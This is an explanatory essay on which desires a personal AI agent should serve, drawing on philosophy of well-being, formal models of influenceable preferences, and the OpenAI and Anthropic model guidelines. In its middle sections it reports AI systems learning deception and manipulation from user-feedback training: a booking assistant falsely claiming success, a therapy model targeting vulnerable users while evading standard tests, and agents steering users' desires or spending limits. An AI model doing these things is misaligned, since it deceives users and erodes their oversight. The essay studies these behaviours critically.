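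### Being disposed to act and being attracted

If wanting something is just being disposed to bring it about, it takes little to have a desire. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *AI Wellbeing*, argue that even some existing software has desires in this sense. One of their examples is a character controlled by a language model in a simulated town. Its description included the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party, and it invited every resident and worked their suggestions into the plan.

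The philosopher Warren Quinn imagined a man who is disposed to turn on any radio he finds switched off. The man doesn't want to hear music or news, and he sees nothing good about radios being on. It's hard to believe that turning them on makes his life better.

Chris Heathwood's *Which Desires Are Relevant to Well-Being?* (2019) distinguishes two senses of "desire". In the first, a person desires whatever she is disposed to pursue, while in the second she desires only what she finds appealing and is drawn to. Heathwood proposes that only desires of the second kind, which he calls genuine attraction, bear on welfare. On this view, the radio man's desire doesn't count toward his welfare, and neither does a person's desire to do something wholly out of duty.

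The main objection is that people can want important things without being attracted to them. A woman with severe depression may go to a doctor because she wants to recover, even though she feels no enthusiasm at the thought of recovery. A defender of the rule can reply that recovery benefits her by restoring her attraction to other things, but it still seems odd that her wish to get well does not itself count.

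Heathwood's rule would be a poor target for an agent, whether or not he is right about welfare. Dana is not attracted to filing her tax return, which is why she wants the agent to do it. The distinction is more useful when an agent infers desires from behaviour. If she opens the same news site forty times a day and feels worse each time, the agent shouldn't conclude that she would like more news.

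### Desires about distant matters

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit described a case where you meet an ill stranger on a train and come to want her to be cured. You never hear of her again, and years later she recovers. The desire-satisfaction theory implies that her recovery made your life better, which few people believe. Philosophers call this the scope problem, because people desire many things besides their own welfare.

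Requiring the person to be informed doesn't exclude the desire for the stranger to recover, since a fully informed and rational person could still have it. Another proposal counts only desires for things that could not happen unless the person existed at the time. This excludes the desire for the stranger's recovery, but it counts a desire to do one's duty at enormous personal sacrifice.

Barrett (2025), in *A Simple Solution to the Scope Problem*, proposes that something is good for a person to the extent that she desires it *for her own sake*. Philosophers usually describe a desire by who has it, what it is for and how strong it is. Barrett adds a fourth element, the person for whose sake one has it. A father could want his daughter to win an award for her sake or for his own, and these desires differ even if they are equally strong. On this view, if you want a stranger to recover from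 an illness only for her sake, her recovery does nothing for your welfare. Parents often want their children to do well partly for the parents' own sake, which would explain why a child's success can benefit a parent.

This may seem circular, because the theory was supposed to explain what is good for you, and wanting something for your own sake might just mean wanting it because it is good for you. Barrett replies that we can want something for a person's sake without wanting it because it is good for them. A parent might tell her grown-up son that he is doing very well out of a life of villainy, but that she wants him to be a better person for his sake, even if it leaves him worse off. This reply is fair if "for his sake" has a clear meaning here. Barrett thinks the phrase needs no further analysis, and he offers none to readers who find it obscure.

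An agent should not follow a rule of serving only what its user wants for the user's own sake. Suppose Dana asks her agent to send €50 to a woman's hospital fund. She wants this entirely for the woman's sake, so the rule would give the agent no reason to send it. The agent would also struggle to apply the rule, because a father's emails about his daughter's award might read the same whether he wanted it for her sake or his own.

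### Desires about how other people fare

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin drew a similar distinction for politics in *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977). A personal preference is for one's own enjoyment of some good or opportunity, and an external preference is for other people to receive goods or go without them. Suppose a town must choose between a swimming pool and a theatre. If people who never swim support the pool because they admire swimmers, their support adds weight to the swimmers' own preferences. If many residents despise a minority, the minority's preferences lose weight in the same way. Dworkin thought that counting external preferences failed to treat people as equals, and that a sum of preferences should leave external preferences out.

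H. L. A. Hart objected that this isn't double counting, because the swimmer and her admirer are each counted once. The rule also excludes kind preferences about other people along with contemptuous ones. And the two sorts of preference are often hard to separate. For example, someone who wants to study only among people of her own race has a preference about her own life that depends on a view about others. Dworkin accepted this last point and used it to argue for individual rights that majorities cannot override.

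Dworkin's rule suits a system that adds up the desires of a whole town better than it suits an agent working for one person. Dana's wish to make up with her brother is partly about how he fares, but her agent should not disregard it for that reason. The agent has more reason to question her wish to see her cousin humiliated, because fulfilling it would harm the cousin, not because it concerns another person.

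### What Dana would want if she knew more

The concert is a simpler case. Dana wants to travel to Paris because she thinks the band is playing, and she would lose interest if she knew it was not. An agent can look for an **informed desire**, meaning what she would desire with relevant information and sound reasoning, in four steps:

1. List what she wants now and the beliefs on which each desire depends.
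2. Replace the false beliefs with true ones and add relevant facts that she lacks.
3. Correct mistakes in her reasoning, such as overlooking that two of her plans clash.
4. See which desires survive, which disappear and which new ones appear.

In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), Richard Brandt proposed a demanding test of whether a desire would survive if the person repeatedly and vividly brought the relevant facts to mind. A smoker who had properly imagined the diseases smoking causes might no longer want a cigarette, but if she still wanted one, her desire would pass the test.

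Knowing more can also remove a reason for wanting something. Dana wants a guidebook to Lisbon, but if she already knew everything about the city, she would have no use for one. Peter Railton avoided this problem in the 1980s by asking what the informed person would want her actual, uninformed self to want. An informed Dana could well want the actual Dana to have the guidebook.

Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition takes the idea much further. He designed it for a superintelligent system acting on behalf of humanity, and an ordinary personal agent could not carry it out. The system would go roughly as follows:

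1. It models what existing people want and how they think.
2. It works out what they would want if they knew more. In Yudkowsky's example, Fred chooses box A because he thinks that it holds a diamond. If the diamond is in box B, then in the relevant sense Fred wants box B.
3. It gives the modelled people more capacity to think, so that they see further consequences of what they want.
4. It lets them become more like the people they wish they were. A man who hates his own jealousy would lose some of it.
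5. It lets them develop together, so that they influence one another as people in a maturing society do.
6. It acts on the wishes that converge and holds back where they conflict or where it can't predict them.

The system should also extrapolate people's wishes in the way that they would want it to. Yudkowsky suggested tracking three warning signs: *spread*, when the system can't tell what someone would want; *muddle*, when the extrapolated wishes contradict each other; and *distance*, when it would be hard to explain the result to the person as she is now.

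The procedure's designers would still have to make many choices. Nick Bostrom pointed out that they must decide whose wishes to include at the start, including whether to count people with severe dementia, and that starting only from humans might be ungenerous to animals and digital minds. It is also unclear how much the wishes of billions of people would converge, or whether the result would depend on the order of the steps.

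### Does the idealised Dana have authority over the actual one?

David Sobel and Connie Rosati, writing separately in the mid-1990s, doubted that a fully informed person could make the judgments these theories require. To judge which life would be best for Dana, that person would need to know what living each possible life is like. Sobel pointed out that she can't learn this by living them one after another, because someone who remembers a career in finance does not experience life in a closed religious community as a person who had never known anything else would. We could imagine wiping her memory between lives and restoring it at the end, but Sobel saw no reason to expect that the resulting person would have one stable point of view from which to compare them.

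Sobel also worried that a fully informed Dana might see her former, ordinary life much as Dana would see life after severe brain damage, and conclude that it would be better for Dana to die.

Rosati's objection concerns identity as well as knowledge. What a person can appreciate depends on her temperament and history, so anyone able to appreciate every possible life would have to be very different from Dana. Dana may have no reason to care what such a different person would want for her, and if she has none, the account has not described what is good *for Dana*.

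These objections are much weaker against small corrections. Dana doesn't need to experience many different lives to learn that a concert is cancelled, and she would thank the agent for telling her. She would recognise the correction as serving what she already wanted, which gives the slightly better informed Dana some authority. That authority weakens as the idealisation goes further. If the agent reports that an ideal Dana would give up her career, the actual Dana can't question this ideal self or check the agent's model of her. The agent would in effect be relying on its own forecast and attributing it to Dana. Yudkowsky's measure of distance reflects this problem but doesn't set a limit on how much distance is acceptable.

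### Desires at different times

Suppose Dana decides in January to exercise for half an hour every day. At 11:30 pm on the tenth, she has not exercised and very much wants to go to bed. An agent could serve her earlier desire, her present one or the one she will have in the morning. Developers face the same choice on a larger scale when they train a model on what people want in one year and deploy it in the next.

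It gets harder if the agent can influence which desires she ends up with. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024), Carroll, Foote and colleagues built a formal model of the problem. They started from the Markov decision process, a standard model of step-by-step decisions in which a system moves between states by choosing actions and collects a reward at each step. The usual version has one fixed reward function. Theirs, the dynamic reward Markov decision process, has five parts:

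- S, the possible states of the world;
- Θ, the possible states of mind of the person, each written θ;
- A, the actions available to the AI system;
- T(sₜ₊₁, θₜ₊₁ | sₜ, θₜ, aₜ), the probability of the next state of the world and the next state of mind, given the current ones and the system's action;
- R_θ, the reward function that a person in state of mind θ would use to judge each step.

The system's actions can change how the person judges them. If one plan is best by every reward function the person could come to have, there is no conflict. Otherwise the model is "normatively ambiguous", and the designer must decide which of those reward functions should count.

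In their example, a system can turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist by showing him conspiracy content. Bob now rates seeing this content at −100, but once converted he would rate it at +100 each time. If the system adds up Bob's ratings as he gives them, it gets −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 over three steps, so it converts him.

Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained by reinforcement learning (learning from rewards by trial and error) have roughly this objective, because they add up clicks and each click reflects what the user wants at that moment. A system that first learns a model of someone's preferences and then optimises for it resembles a different rule, which evaluates everything that follows by her initial desires. Such a system can keep her from changing those desires. If Bob is a conspiracy theorist when training starts, the system will keep him one, and will convert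 him back if he recovers. The usual way of training chatbots on human ratings is closest to a third rule, under which the person's final judgment counts. A system can do well under this rule by winning her over by any means, including flattery. These comparisons simplify how real systems work, so they show what the objectives reward, not what every such system will learn to do.

A system that judges outcomes by a person's initial desires may still change those desires. In a case adapted from Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life once he had it. A system that serves his initial ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there even though he was unhappy.

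### Which option each rule selects

Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules for deciding which desires count. To see how they differ, suppose Dana wants to make up with her brother and see more of her friends. Her agent has a plan that would score 5 out of 10 by these desires. It could instead use its suggestions to get her to want bargains and television, which it can easily supply. That plan would score 9 by her new desires and 2 by her old ones.

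In this example, the scores are monthly, the agent plans for a year, and steering her takes one month, during which she still has her old desires. The first plan would score 4 by her new desires, and doing nothing would score 3 by either set. Her desires would change only if the agent steered her.

| Rule | Which desires judge the plan | Serve present desires | Change her desires | Selected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
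| Real-time reward | Those she has each month | 12 × 5 = 60 | 2 + 11 × 9 = 101 | Change |
| Final reward | Those she ends up with | 12 × 5 = 60 | 12 × 9 = 108 | Change |
| Initial reward | Those she starts with | 12 × 5 = 60 | 12 × 2 = 24 | Serve |
| Natural shifts reward | Those she would have had without the agent | 12 × 5 = 60 | 12 × 2 = 24 | Serve |
| Constrained real-time reward | Those she has each month, but the agent may not alter how they develop | 12 × 5 = 60 | Ruled out | Serve |
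| Myopic reward | Those she has this month, ignoring later months | 5 | 2 | Serve |
| Privileged reward | A set that the designer picks | 60 by the old, 48 by the new | 24 by the old, 108 by the new | Serve if the designer picks the old, change if the new |
| ParetoUD | Both sets, and each must rate the plan at least as high as doing nothing (36) | 60 and 48, so it passes | 24 and 108, so it fails | Serve |

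ParetoUD (Pareto-efficient and unambiguously desirable) picks a plan that passes the test in the last row and that no other passing plan improves on. Informed desires and coherent extrapolated volition are versions of privileged reward, because each treats one set of desires as correct.

Most of the rules leave Dana's desires alone here, but small changes to the example would change the outcome. If she would have lost interest in her brother after a month anyway, the natural shifts rule scores changing her at 101 and serving her at 49, so the agent speeds up her loss of interest. If the first month of steering came with a treat that she now rates at 6, the myopic rule would select steering. If the first plan scored 2 instead of 4 by her new desires, it would also fail the ParetoUD test, and the agent would do nothing all year.

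Planning further ahead doesn't make the real-time rule safer. Carroll and colleagues consider cases with two possible reward functions, where the change between them is certain and permanent. They prove that a system with a long enough horizon will cause the change if the person's long-run average rating would be higher after it than it could be without it. Dana's case meets this condition, since 9 is more than 5. Short horizons are also a problem, because clickbait is rewarded immediately and a system that looks only one step ahead doesn't account for the trust it loses later.

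We also can't tell from the scores which answer is right. Suppose Dana now mainly wants to gamble, and the change would make her lose her taste for it. The scores could be the same, yet many people would now favour the change. Whether an influence is legitimate depends on what the desires are and how the agent changes them, and the table includes neither. Carroll and colleagues conclude that designers must either accept a very cautious system or make contestable judgments about which influences are acceptable. They also assume that the designer knows all the person's possible reward functions, so uncertainty about what she wants would make the problem harder.

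### Models that learned to influence their users

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues tested whether language models learn such behaviour in training. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that its developer had already trained to be safe. It talked to users simulated by other language models, which gave each conversation a thumbs up or a thumbs down. The researchers then trained it towards the conversations the simulated users liked and away from those they disliked, and repeated the process over several rounds.

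In one of the four settings, the model was a booking assistant, much like Dana's agent. The booking tool always returned an error that the user could not see. Users tended to give bad ratings when the assistant admitted the error, so it learned to say the booking had gone through. It also learned to talk people out of travelling, for example by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in such weather. In another setting, users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. The model learned to leave out the bad consequences, because these simulated users enjoyed the experience and gave higher ratings afterwards.

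In a therapy setting where the researchers made only 2% of users willing to reward harmful encouragement, the model also learned to recognise those users from their descriptions. It gave them harmful encouragement while behaving well with nearly everyone else. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language showed no difference between this model and the original.

Attempts to fix this had mixed results. Adding ordinary safety data did little in the therapy setting, even when it made up three-quarters of the training data. Using a second model to remove harmful conversations often helped. In the booking task, this filtering stopped the assistant from lying about successful bookings, but the assistant then did more to steer people away from booking, which is harder to spot. When the researchers asked a model trained in the therapy setting to write out its reasoning, it nearly always justified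 harmful answers by appealing to the user's well-being. That sounds like paternalism, though written reasoning may not reflect how a model reached its answer.

The experiment shows that training on approval can teach a model to manipulate, but not that a model can give real people new desires, since it involved no real users. Williams and colleagues also admit that the smoking setup was unrealistic. The model mostly learned to get better ratings from users whose desires stayed the same. The booking assistant came closest to changing a desire when it made a traveller doubt that she wanted to travel. The researchers also tried longer conversations of up to ten steps, which would give the model more time to influence users gradually, but training became too unstable to increase the harmful behaviour much.

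Later papers give similar warnings. *Moloch's Bargain* (2025) studies models that compete for simulated audiences and suggests that the models' outputs could increasingly shape what people prefer. It leaves training on real people's feedback to future work, and notes that real users might punish fabrications because they can draw on outside knowledge. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) favours personalised models but warns of "preference laundering", in which a system slowly moves a user towards wanting what is commercially or politically useful, and then appears to be serving her wishes.

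Social media studies provide better evidence about real people. In an experiment on 689,003 Facebook users, changing what appeared in their feeds changed the emotions they expressed. In another, people who gave up Facebook before the 2018 US election became less politically polarised. Both studies are evidence against assuming that software leaves people's attitudes unchanged, although neither involved an agent acting for a user.

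### Constructive alignment

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, cite both Facebook studies and conclude that systems like these can't avoid influencing what people want, so developers should govern the influence instead of trying to eliminate it. They start from three claims about preferences:

- They come in layers, from momentary wants through practical goals and personal commitments to abstract values.
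- They change with age, circumstances and the choices a person makes.
- People form them partly through interaction, including by answering questions about them. More people favour a medical treatment when they hear its survival rate than when they hear the equivalent death rate.

Kanwal and Tran agree with Carroll and colleagues that preferences belong inside the model, but they think that ParetoUD would often recommend doing nothing. In their own proposal, the system tries to improve the person's well-being over time, which includes objective flourishing as well as satisfied preferences. It may do so only within five constraints on how it affects her:

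1. **Inner coherence.** It should not put the layers of her preferences into lasting conflict.
2. **Reflective endorsement.** She should not reject what happened when she looks back on it at the end.
3. **Bounded influence.** Her preferences should not move too far from where they would have gone under a baseline, such as minimal intervention or, in education, a human tutor.
4. **Epistemic integrity.** It should not make her factual beliefs less accurate where her preferences depend on them.
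5. **Empowerment under uncertainty.** The less sure it is of what she wants, the more it should keep her options open.

The fourth constraint would stop Dana's agent from keeping her in Lisbon by telling her that the return flights are full. The first two would not reliably stop it from steering her towards television. Giving up on her brother might make her preferences more coherent, and by the time she looks back on the year, the agent has changed her into someone who rates it at 9. So the limit on influence has to provide most of the protection.

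That limit has two parts, both based on the distance between Dana's expected preferences with the agent and under the baseline. Kanwal and Tran cap this distance at each time step, and they also cap its sum over all the steps. They intend the first cap to limit the speed of change, but as written it limits how far her preferences may be from the baseline at any one time. Under the second cap, if the agent helps Dana to stop wanting cigarettes and the change lasts, the distance is added to the sum again every month. A small lasting improvement could therefore add more to the sum than a large change that soon wore off.

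Kanwal and Tran call the proposal a sketch and do not test it. They leave open how to measure the distance, what baseline to use and how large the limits should be. They also accept that a baseline of no intervention fails people whose preferences already involve addiction or violence. Designers who use the framework must state these choices, but they are much the same choices the eight rules required.

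### Are preferences about conduct any safer?

The preference-based account seems to avoid much of this, since an agent that only has to act as Dana wants gains nothing by giving her a taste for television. But it might gain by changing how she wants it to act. Suppose it asks for approval so often, and over such small sums, that she raises its spending limit from €300 to €1,000 to make it stop. It can then buy an €800 ticket and still conform to her preferences.

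The booking experiment shows that this worry is realistic. A thumbs up expresses a person's judgment of the assistant's conduct, and the model learned to manipulate people to get it. Focusing an agent on how people judge its conduct does not protect them if training rewards the agent for winning their approval.

Preferences about conduct also change over time. In one of Carroll and colleagues' examples, Alice asks her assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any future requests for junk food. Later she tells it to forget that and order her a burger. Both are instructions about conduct, so the preference-based account needs a rule for choosing between them, just as the desire-based account does.

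Still, conduct is easier to protect in some ways. An agent that treats Dana's limits as conditions to meet rather than a score to raise has no built-in reason to loosen them. Dana can also have preferences about influence itself, such as "don't try to change my mind about my brother", and an agent could follow such a preference without knowing which of her desires are the right ones. Carroll and colleagues' model can't represent this kind of preference directly, because its reward functions score actions and events but not changes from one reward function to another.

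Changes in permissions are also easier to trace than changes in desires. If Dana raises her spending limit, the system can record the old limit, the new one and what the agent said to her just before. A designer could require her to confirm the change later, without the agent's involvement. It would be much harder to trace how she came to care less about her brother, and by then she might not think anything had gone wrong.

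## Working out what a request means

Most of an agent's work starts with a request, whether it serves Dana's preferences about its conduct or her desires in general, and people rarely put everything they mean into a request. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026), which looks at underspecified queries to AI research agents, cites a 1968 paper by the information scientist Robert Taylor on how library users ask questions. Taylor thought that a person begins with a vague sense that something is missing, forms a rambling description of it in her head and turns that into a clear question. She then adjusts the question to what she thinks the library can answer. Dana may have made a similar adjustment when she asked for "the cheapest flight to Lisbon on Friday", because she is used to searching travel sites by place, date and price.

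### From the wording to an intention

Suppose Dana lets the agent see her calendar. It lists a meeting in Lisbon at 2 pm on Friday but doesn't show whether she is going in person or joining by video. The agent can get from her request to a decision in five steps.

1. Work out what the words mean taken literally. Dana wants the agent to book a flight, not just list some, and she wants the cheapest one to Lisbon on Friday. Even this leaves gaps, such as whether the price should include a suitcase.
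2. Look for a purpose that makes sense of the request. People seldom want a flight for its own sake, and the meeting would explain why she is going to that city on that day.
3. Apply the limits she has already set on the agent's conduct. If she has told it to ask before spending over €300, it must do so on every reading of the request.
4. See what ambiguity is left and whether it affects the choice. The suitcase doesn't matter if the same flight is cheapest with or without one. It does matter whether Dana has to be in Lisbon by two, because only the €320 flight gets her there in time.
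5. Ask her, or choose a reading and tell her what it assumed.

The agent can't use a purpose it found in the second step to loosen a limit in the third. Otherwise, an agent convinced that Dana needs to be at the meeting might conclude that she would want it to spend the €320 without asking. Here the agent has to ask her anyway because of the limit, so it can settle the price and the purpose with one question: "The €74 flight lands after your 2 pm meeting, and the only one that gets there in time costs €320. Which should I book?" This is better than asking whether she has any preferences, since she may not know that only the €320 flight arrives in time.

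Stating an assumption works well when the user can easily undo the result. If Dana could cancel the 12:30 flight for free within a day, the agent could book it and tell her it had assumed she needed to be there by two. But it has to tell her while she can still cancel, and somewhere she will see it.

### Weighing one reading against another

Bayes' rule combines what Dana was likely to intend in the first place with what she actually wrote:

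P(intention | words) = P(words | intention) × P(intention) / P(words).

P(intention) is the prior, or how likely the intention was before the agent saw the request. P(words | intention) is the likelihood, or how probable it is that someone with that intention would write those words. P(words) is the same for every intention, so the probability of an intention given the words is proportional to the likelihood times the prior. The agent can multiply these two for each intention and divide by the total. With some invented numbers for Dana, this gives:

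| What Dana intends | Prior | Likelihood | Product | Probability given her words |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lowest fare, whatever the time | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.27 | 0.27 / 0.62 ≈ 0.44 |
| Lowest fare that makes the meeting | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.35 / 0.62 ≈ 0.56 |

If a mistake would be costly, these are too close for the agent to buy a ticket without asking her. How sure it needs to be depends on how much worse a wrong booking would be than an interruption.

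The first likelihood is higher because someone who cared only about price would nearly always write something like this, whereas someone with a meeting at two would often mention it. The philosopher Paul Grice argued that listeners expect a cooperative speaker to give them as much information as they need, so what Dana leaves out is also evidence. But she might have left out the meeting because she knows the agent can see her calendar. If that raises the second likelihood to 0.8, the probability that she needs to make the meeting rises to about 0.67.

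The agent can also look for more evidence before it bothers her. Suppose the calendar entry gives a street address. Dana includes one for 80% of the meetings she attends in person and 20% of those she joins by video. If the address tells the agent nothing about how she words her requests, it can use 0.44 and 0.56 as its new priors:

(0.56 × 0.8) / (0.56 × 0.8 + 0.44 × 0.2) ≈ 0.84.

Language models don't normally do this calculation explicitly, but it helps show where an agent can go wrong. One problem is that the rule compares only the intentions on the agent's list. If Dana has to collect some keys in Lisbon before noon, neither flight will do, yet the agent's two probabilities will still add up to one.

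An agent can also estimate the wrong probability. Suppose Dana has often told her agent how much she misses her brother, and she now asks it to book a flight. The agent could be 90% sure that she wants to make up with him, yet almost certain that she didn't mean it to do anything about that. She would have typed the same words whether or not she wanted a reconciliation, so the request is no evidence that she does. Only a desire-based agent would act on its 90% confidence that she wants one.

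### How developers began training models to infer intentions

Early language models, such as GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, predicted how a piece of text would continue rather than treating it as a request. When someone asked GPT-3 to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, it could reply with a list of similar requests, because such requests often appear in lists.

In 2022 Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI published *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, which introduced InstructGPT. They wanted the model to act on users' explicit intentions, such as following an instruction, and on implicit ones, such as staying truthful and avoiding harmful answers. About 40 contractors, who had to infer what the writer of each prompt wanted, wrote example answers and ranked the model's outputs. The researchers then trained the model on these answers and rankings.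 People preferred answers from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those from the original GPT-3 with 175 billion.

The phrase "implicit intentions" covers two different things here. One is an intention the user didn't mention, such as Dana's need to reach her meeting. The other is a standard, such as truthfulness or harmlessness, that a model should arguably meet whether or not the user cares about it. Someone who asks for a vicious joke doesn't implicitly intend it to be harmless. The contractors were also mostly judging strangers' prompts, so the model learned what they thought a user probably meant, and in Bayesian terms their guesses supplied much of the prior.

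InstructGPT also took some requests too much at face value. It sometimes accepted a false premise, as when the researchers asked it why it is important to eat socks after meditating.

Developers still train models on human ratings, but they now also write long documents to guide the raters and the models. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Behavior Specification Transparency* (2025), OpenAI's Model Spec ran to about 28,000 words, and the people labeling training data used it as their rulebook. OpenAI also used it for deliberative alignment, which trains a model to reason about written rules before it answers. Anthropic trains its Claude models with a document it calls a constitution.

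### What OpenAI tells its models

OpenAI published a new edition of the Model Spec on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that more capable models have to understand people's intentions and values because instructions don't cover every situation. The foundation of the new edition's five underlying values is faithfulness to human intent, which OpenAI describes as "understanding and helping people pursue what matters to them" (quoted in Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values*, 2026).

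That could describe a desire-based agent, but the examples mostly concern how to interpret a request. In one from Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026), a person asks for help comparing job offers. The model may use priorities she mentioned earlier, such as predictable hours, provided it shows her these assumptions and lets her correct them.

The October 2025 edition of OpenAI's *Model Spec* covered the earlier steps in more detail. OpenAI told the model to consider the underlying intent and context of an instruction as well as its literal wording. If the intent was unclear, the model should make a safe guess where it could, state its assumptions and ask questions as appropriate. An agent should also try to limit any irreversible harm from a misunderstanding. To avoid trivial questions, the model should generally assume that a user has the goals and preferences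 of an average, reasonable person.

One passage from that edition applies directly to Dana's brother. If a user has trouble with a peer, the model can suggest ways to approach them, but "in no circumstances should it go off and autonomously message the peer". So a user's longer-term goals could affect the model's advice without giving the model permission to act on them.

OpenAI had added a rule about agreed scope the month before. Its *Model Release Notes* compare the agent to a consultant working under a written agreement with a client. The agreement covers which sub-goals the agent may pursue, what it may spend or affect, and when it must stop to ask. In the 2025 edition's example, a user asks for a business trip to London. Before booking anything, the model sends her a short plan with a $4,000 budget, a hotel near Canary Wharf and non-stop flights, which it assumes she prefers. She can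 then correct or approve the plan.

Once the user had approved a scope, the agent had to stay within it even if leaving it seemed to be in her best interest, though it could ask her for a wider one. This is a preference-based rule. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* defends a similar limit on the company's own mission. OpenAI wants to benefit humanity but does not want its models to pursue that goal autonomously. If OpenAI trained them to choose which instructions to obey based on its own view of what is good for society, it would be deciding moral questions for a great many people.

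The 2026 edition gives users more say over side effects. In 2025, users could not override the rule that an agent should minimise and disclose them. Infobae reports that OpenAI has now made this rule a user-level principle. Under the 2025 definitions, users could explicitly override rules at that level, so Dana could presumably tell her agent to give side effects less weight.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found the new edition philosophically and practically similar to the old one. His main new criticism was that many of the added examples have overdetermined answers, so they don't teach a model how to handle difficult cases. The job-offer example seems open to this criticism, because few people would object to a model that tells them what it has assumed. The right response would be less clear if the user had asked for predictable hours two years earlier, when she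 had a baby at home. OpenAI accepts that its current models do not fully follow the new edition (CNA, *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*).

### What Anthropic tells Claude

Under Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026), Claude should consider several things when someone asks it for help:

- the person's immediate desires, meaning the specific outcomes she wants from the conversation;
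- her final goals, or the deeper motivations behind the request;
- background expectations that she might not think to mention, such as keeping a program in the same programming language;
- her autonomy, including her right to make decisions about her own life;
- her wellbeing, including how she does in the long term.

Anthropic's "immediate desires" are close to intentions as defined earlier, because they are what the person is asking for. Claude should interpret them neither too literally nor too liberally. Someone who asks for a word that means "happy" may want several to choose from, while someone who asks for help improving an essay's flow probably doesn't want a different argument. Background expectations are mostly preferences about conduct.

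Final goals are more like desires, and Anthropic limits what Claude should do about them. A user who asks for help with one bug presumably wants her whole program to work, so Claude should point out other bugs it notices but need not fix them. Dana's agent could similarly warn her that the cheapest flight arrives after her meeting and let her decide whether the meeting matters.

Wellbeing doesn't fit either account, because people don't always want what is good for them. It is closest to the fifth target on Gabriel's list, a person's objective interests. Anthropic tries to avoid paternalism by also asking what someone would endorse on reflection, which makes informed preferences part of the target as well. For example, a person who asks for code may not want to learn to write it, and Claude can respect that.

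For most ordinary requests, OpenAI and Anthropic both seem to want the model to use a person's desires to interpret what she asked for and to decide what else to mention, but not as permission to act. Both positions are mainly preference-based, though Anthropic departs further from that approach by asking Claude to care about how the person's life goes.

Some people think this is dangerous. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Claude's new constitution* reported that several acquaintances prefer OpenAI's approach of making models obey orders. They worry that a model with long-term goals could more easily decide to undermine human oversight for the greater good. Something similar could happen on a much smaller scale. An agent that cares about Dana's long-term wellbeing has more reason to interpret a request that was only about a flight as one about her wellbeing.

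Anthropic and OpenAI can't avoid the problem of interpretation by writing more rules, because the model has to interpret those too. In *Claude's new constitution*, Anthropic asks that other training and instructions be consistent with the constitution's spirit as well as its letter. In 2025, OpenAI likewise told models to use the company's broader goals to interpret the Model Spec, but not to pursue those goals directly.

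### Do models ask when they should?

Many questions in standard tests of language models are ambiguous. *Who is the richest club in the championship?* (2026) takes its title from one that doesn't specify the championship, the year or what "richest" means. The researchers built a classifier from a language model to find such questions. It marked about 16% of the questions in the TriviaQA benchmark and over half of those in FRAMES as underspecified.

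A language model then rewrote the underspecified questions without changing the reference answers. Question-answering systems consistently did better on the rewritten versions, which suggests that developers have blamed models for many errors caused by the questions. But adding detail to a question can also make its answer easier to find, so some of the improvement may not come from removing ambiguity.

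An agent can often ask instead of guessing. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) reviews earlier work and concludes that agents perform worse when information is missing, and that letting them ask recovers part of the lost performance. One benchmark in the review, LHAW, has 285 underspecified versions of tasks, and models differ widely in how they seek clarification on them. Another, HiL-Bench, penalises agents for asking too much and for failing to ask when they should.

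Telling a model to ask questions does not solve the problem. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, found that prompted models either asked about every query or asked questions too vague to recover what was missing. Their alternative is to train a model with two rewards. The first depends on how useful the user's reply is. A separate model, which does not change during training, estimates how probable the correct answer is with and without the reply:

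gain = log P(correct answer | request and reply) − log P(correct answer | request).

In Dana's case, suppose the correct answer is a flight that gets her to the meeting on time, and the separate model again gives it a probability of 0.56. If the agent asks whether she needs to arrive by two and her "yes" raises the probability to 0.99, the gain is about 0.57, using natural logarithms. If the agent asks whether there is anything else it should know and she replies "no, thanks", the probability might stay at 0.56 and the gain would be zero. The second reward depends on whether the request was ambiguous, which teaches the model when to ask.

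This method needs a correct answer to train on. Developers can supply one for a flight that has to land by two, but would find it much harder to say how Dana should spend the weekend.

An agent that has decided to ask must also choose what to ask about. *Asking What Matters* (2026) studies this choice with 700 underspecified software tasks in which the agent can question a simulated user before it starts work. It uses Shapley values to estimate how strongly each type of information is associated with success. A Shapley value is the average amount that a piece of information adds, over all the orders in which the agent could learn the pieces.

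Suppose an agent succeeds in 20% of cases like Dana's when it knows neither her deadline nor her spending limit, 70% when it knows only the deadline, 30% when it knows only the limit, and 100% when it knows both. Learning the deadline adds 50 percentage points if the agent learns it first and 70 if it learns it second, so its Shapley value is the average, 60. Learning the limit adds 10 or 30, for a value of 20. An agent that can ask only one question should therefore ask about the deadline. The researchers warn that extra questions can waste the user's effort and fill the agent's context with irrelevant information, which offsets what it learned.

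Studies also have to decide what counts as asking. *AM-Bench* (2026), which compares agents across models and harnesses (the software that connects a model to its tools), counts any explicit request to the user for information, constraints or permission that the task needs. Doubts in the agent's private reasoning don't count, and neither do rhetorical questions or optional offers of further help. When an agent asks, the researchers estimate what would have happened if it had received the missing information. They replace its actual result with its average result on three runs of the same task with full instructions:

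estimated result = (1 − C) × actual result + C × average result with full instructions,

where C is 1 if the agent asked and 0 if it did not. For example, suppose an agent asks in 4 runs out of 10. It succeeds 90% of the time with full instructions and in 30% of the runs where it doesn't ask. Its estimated success rate is 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 54%.

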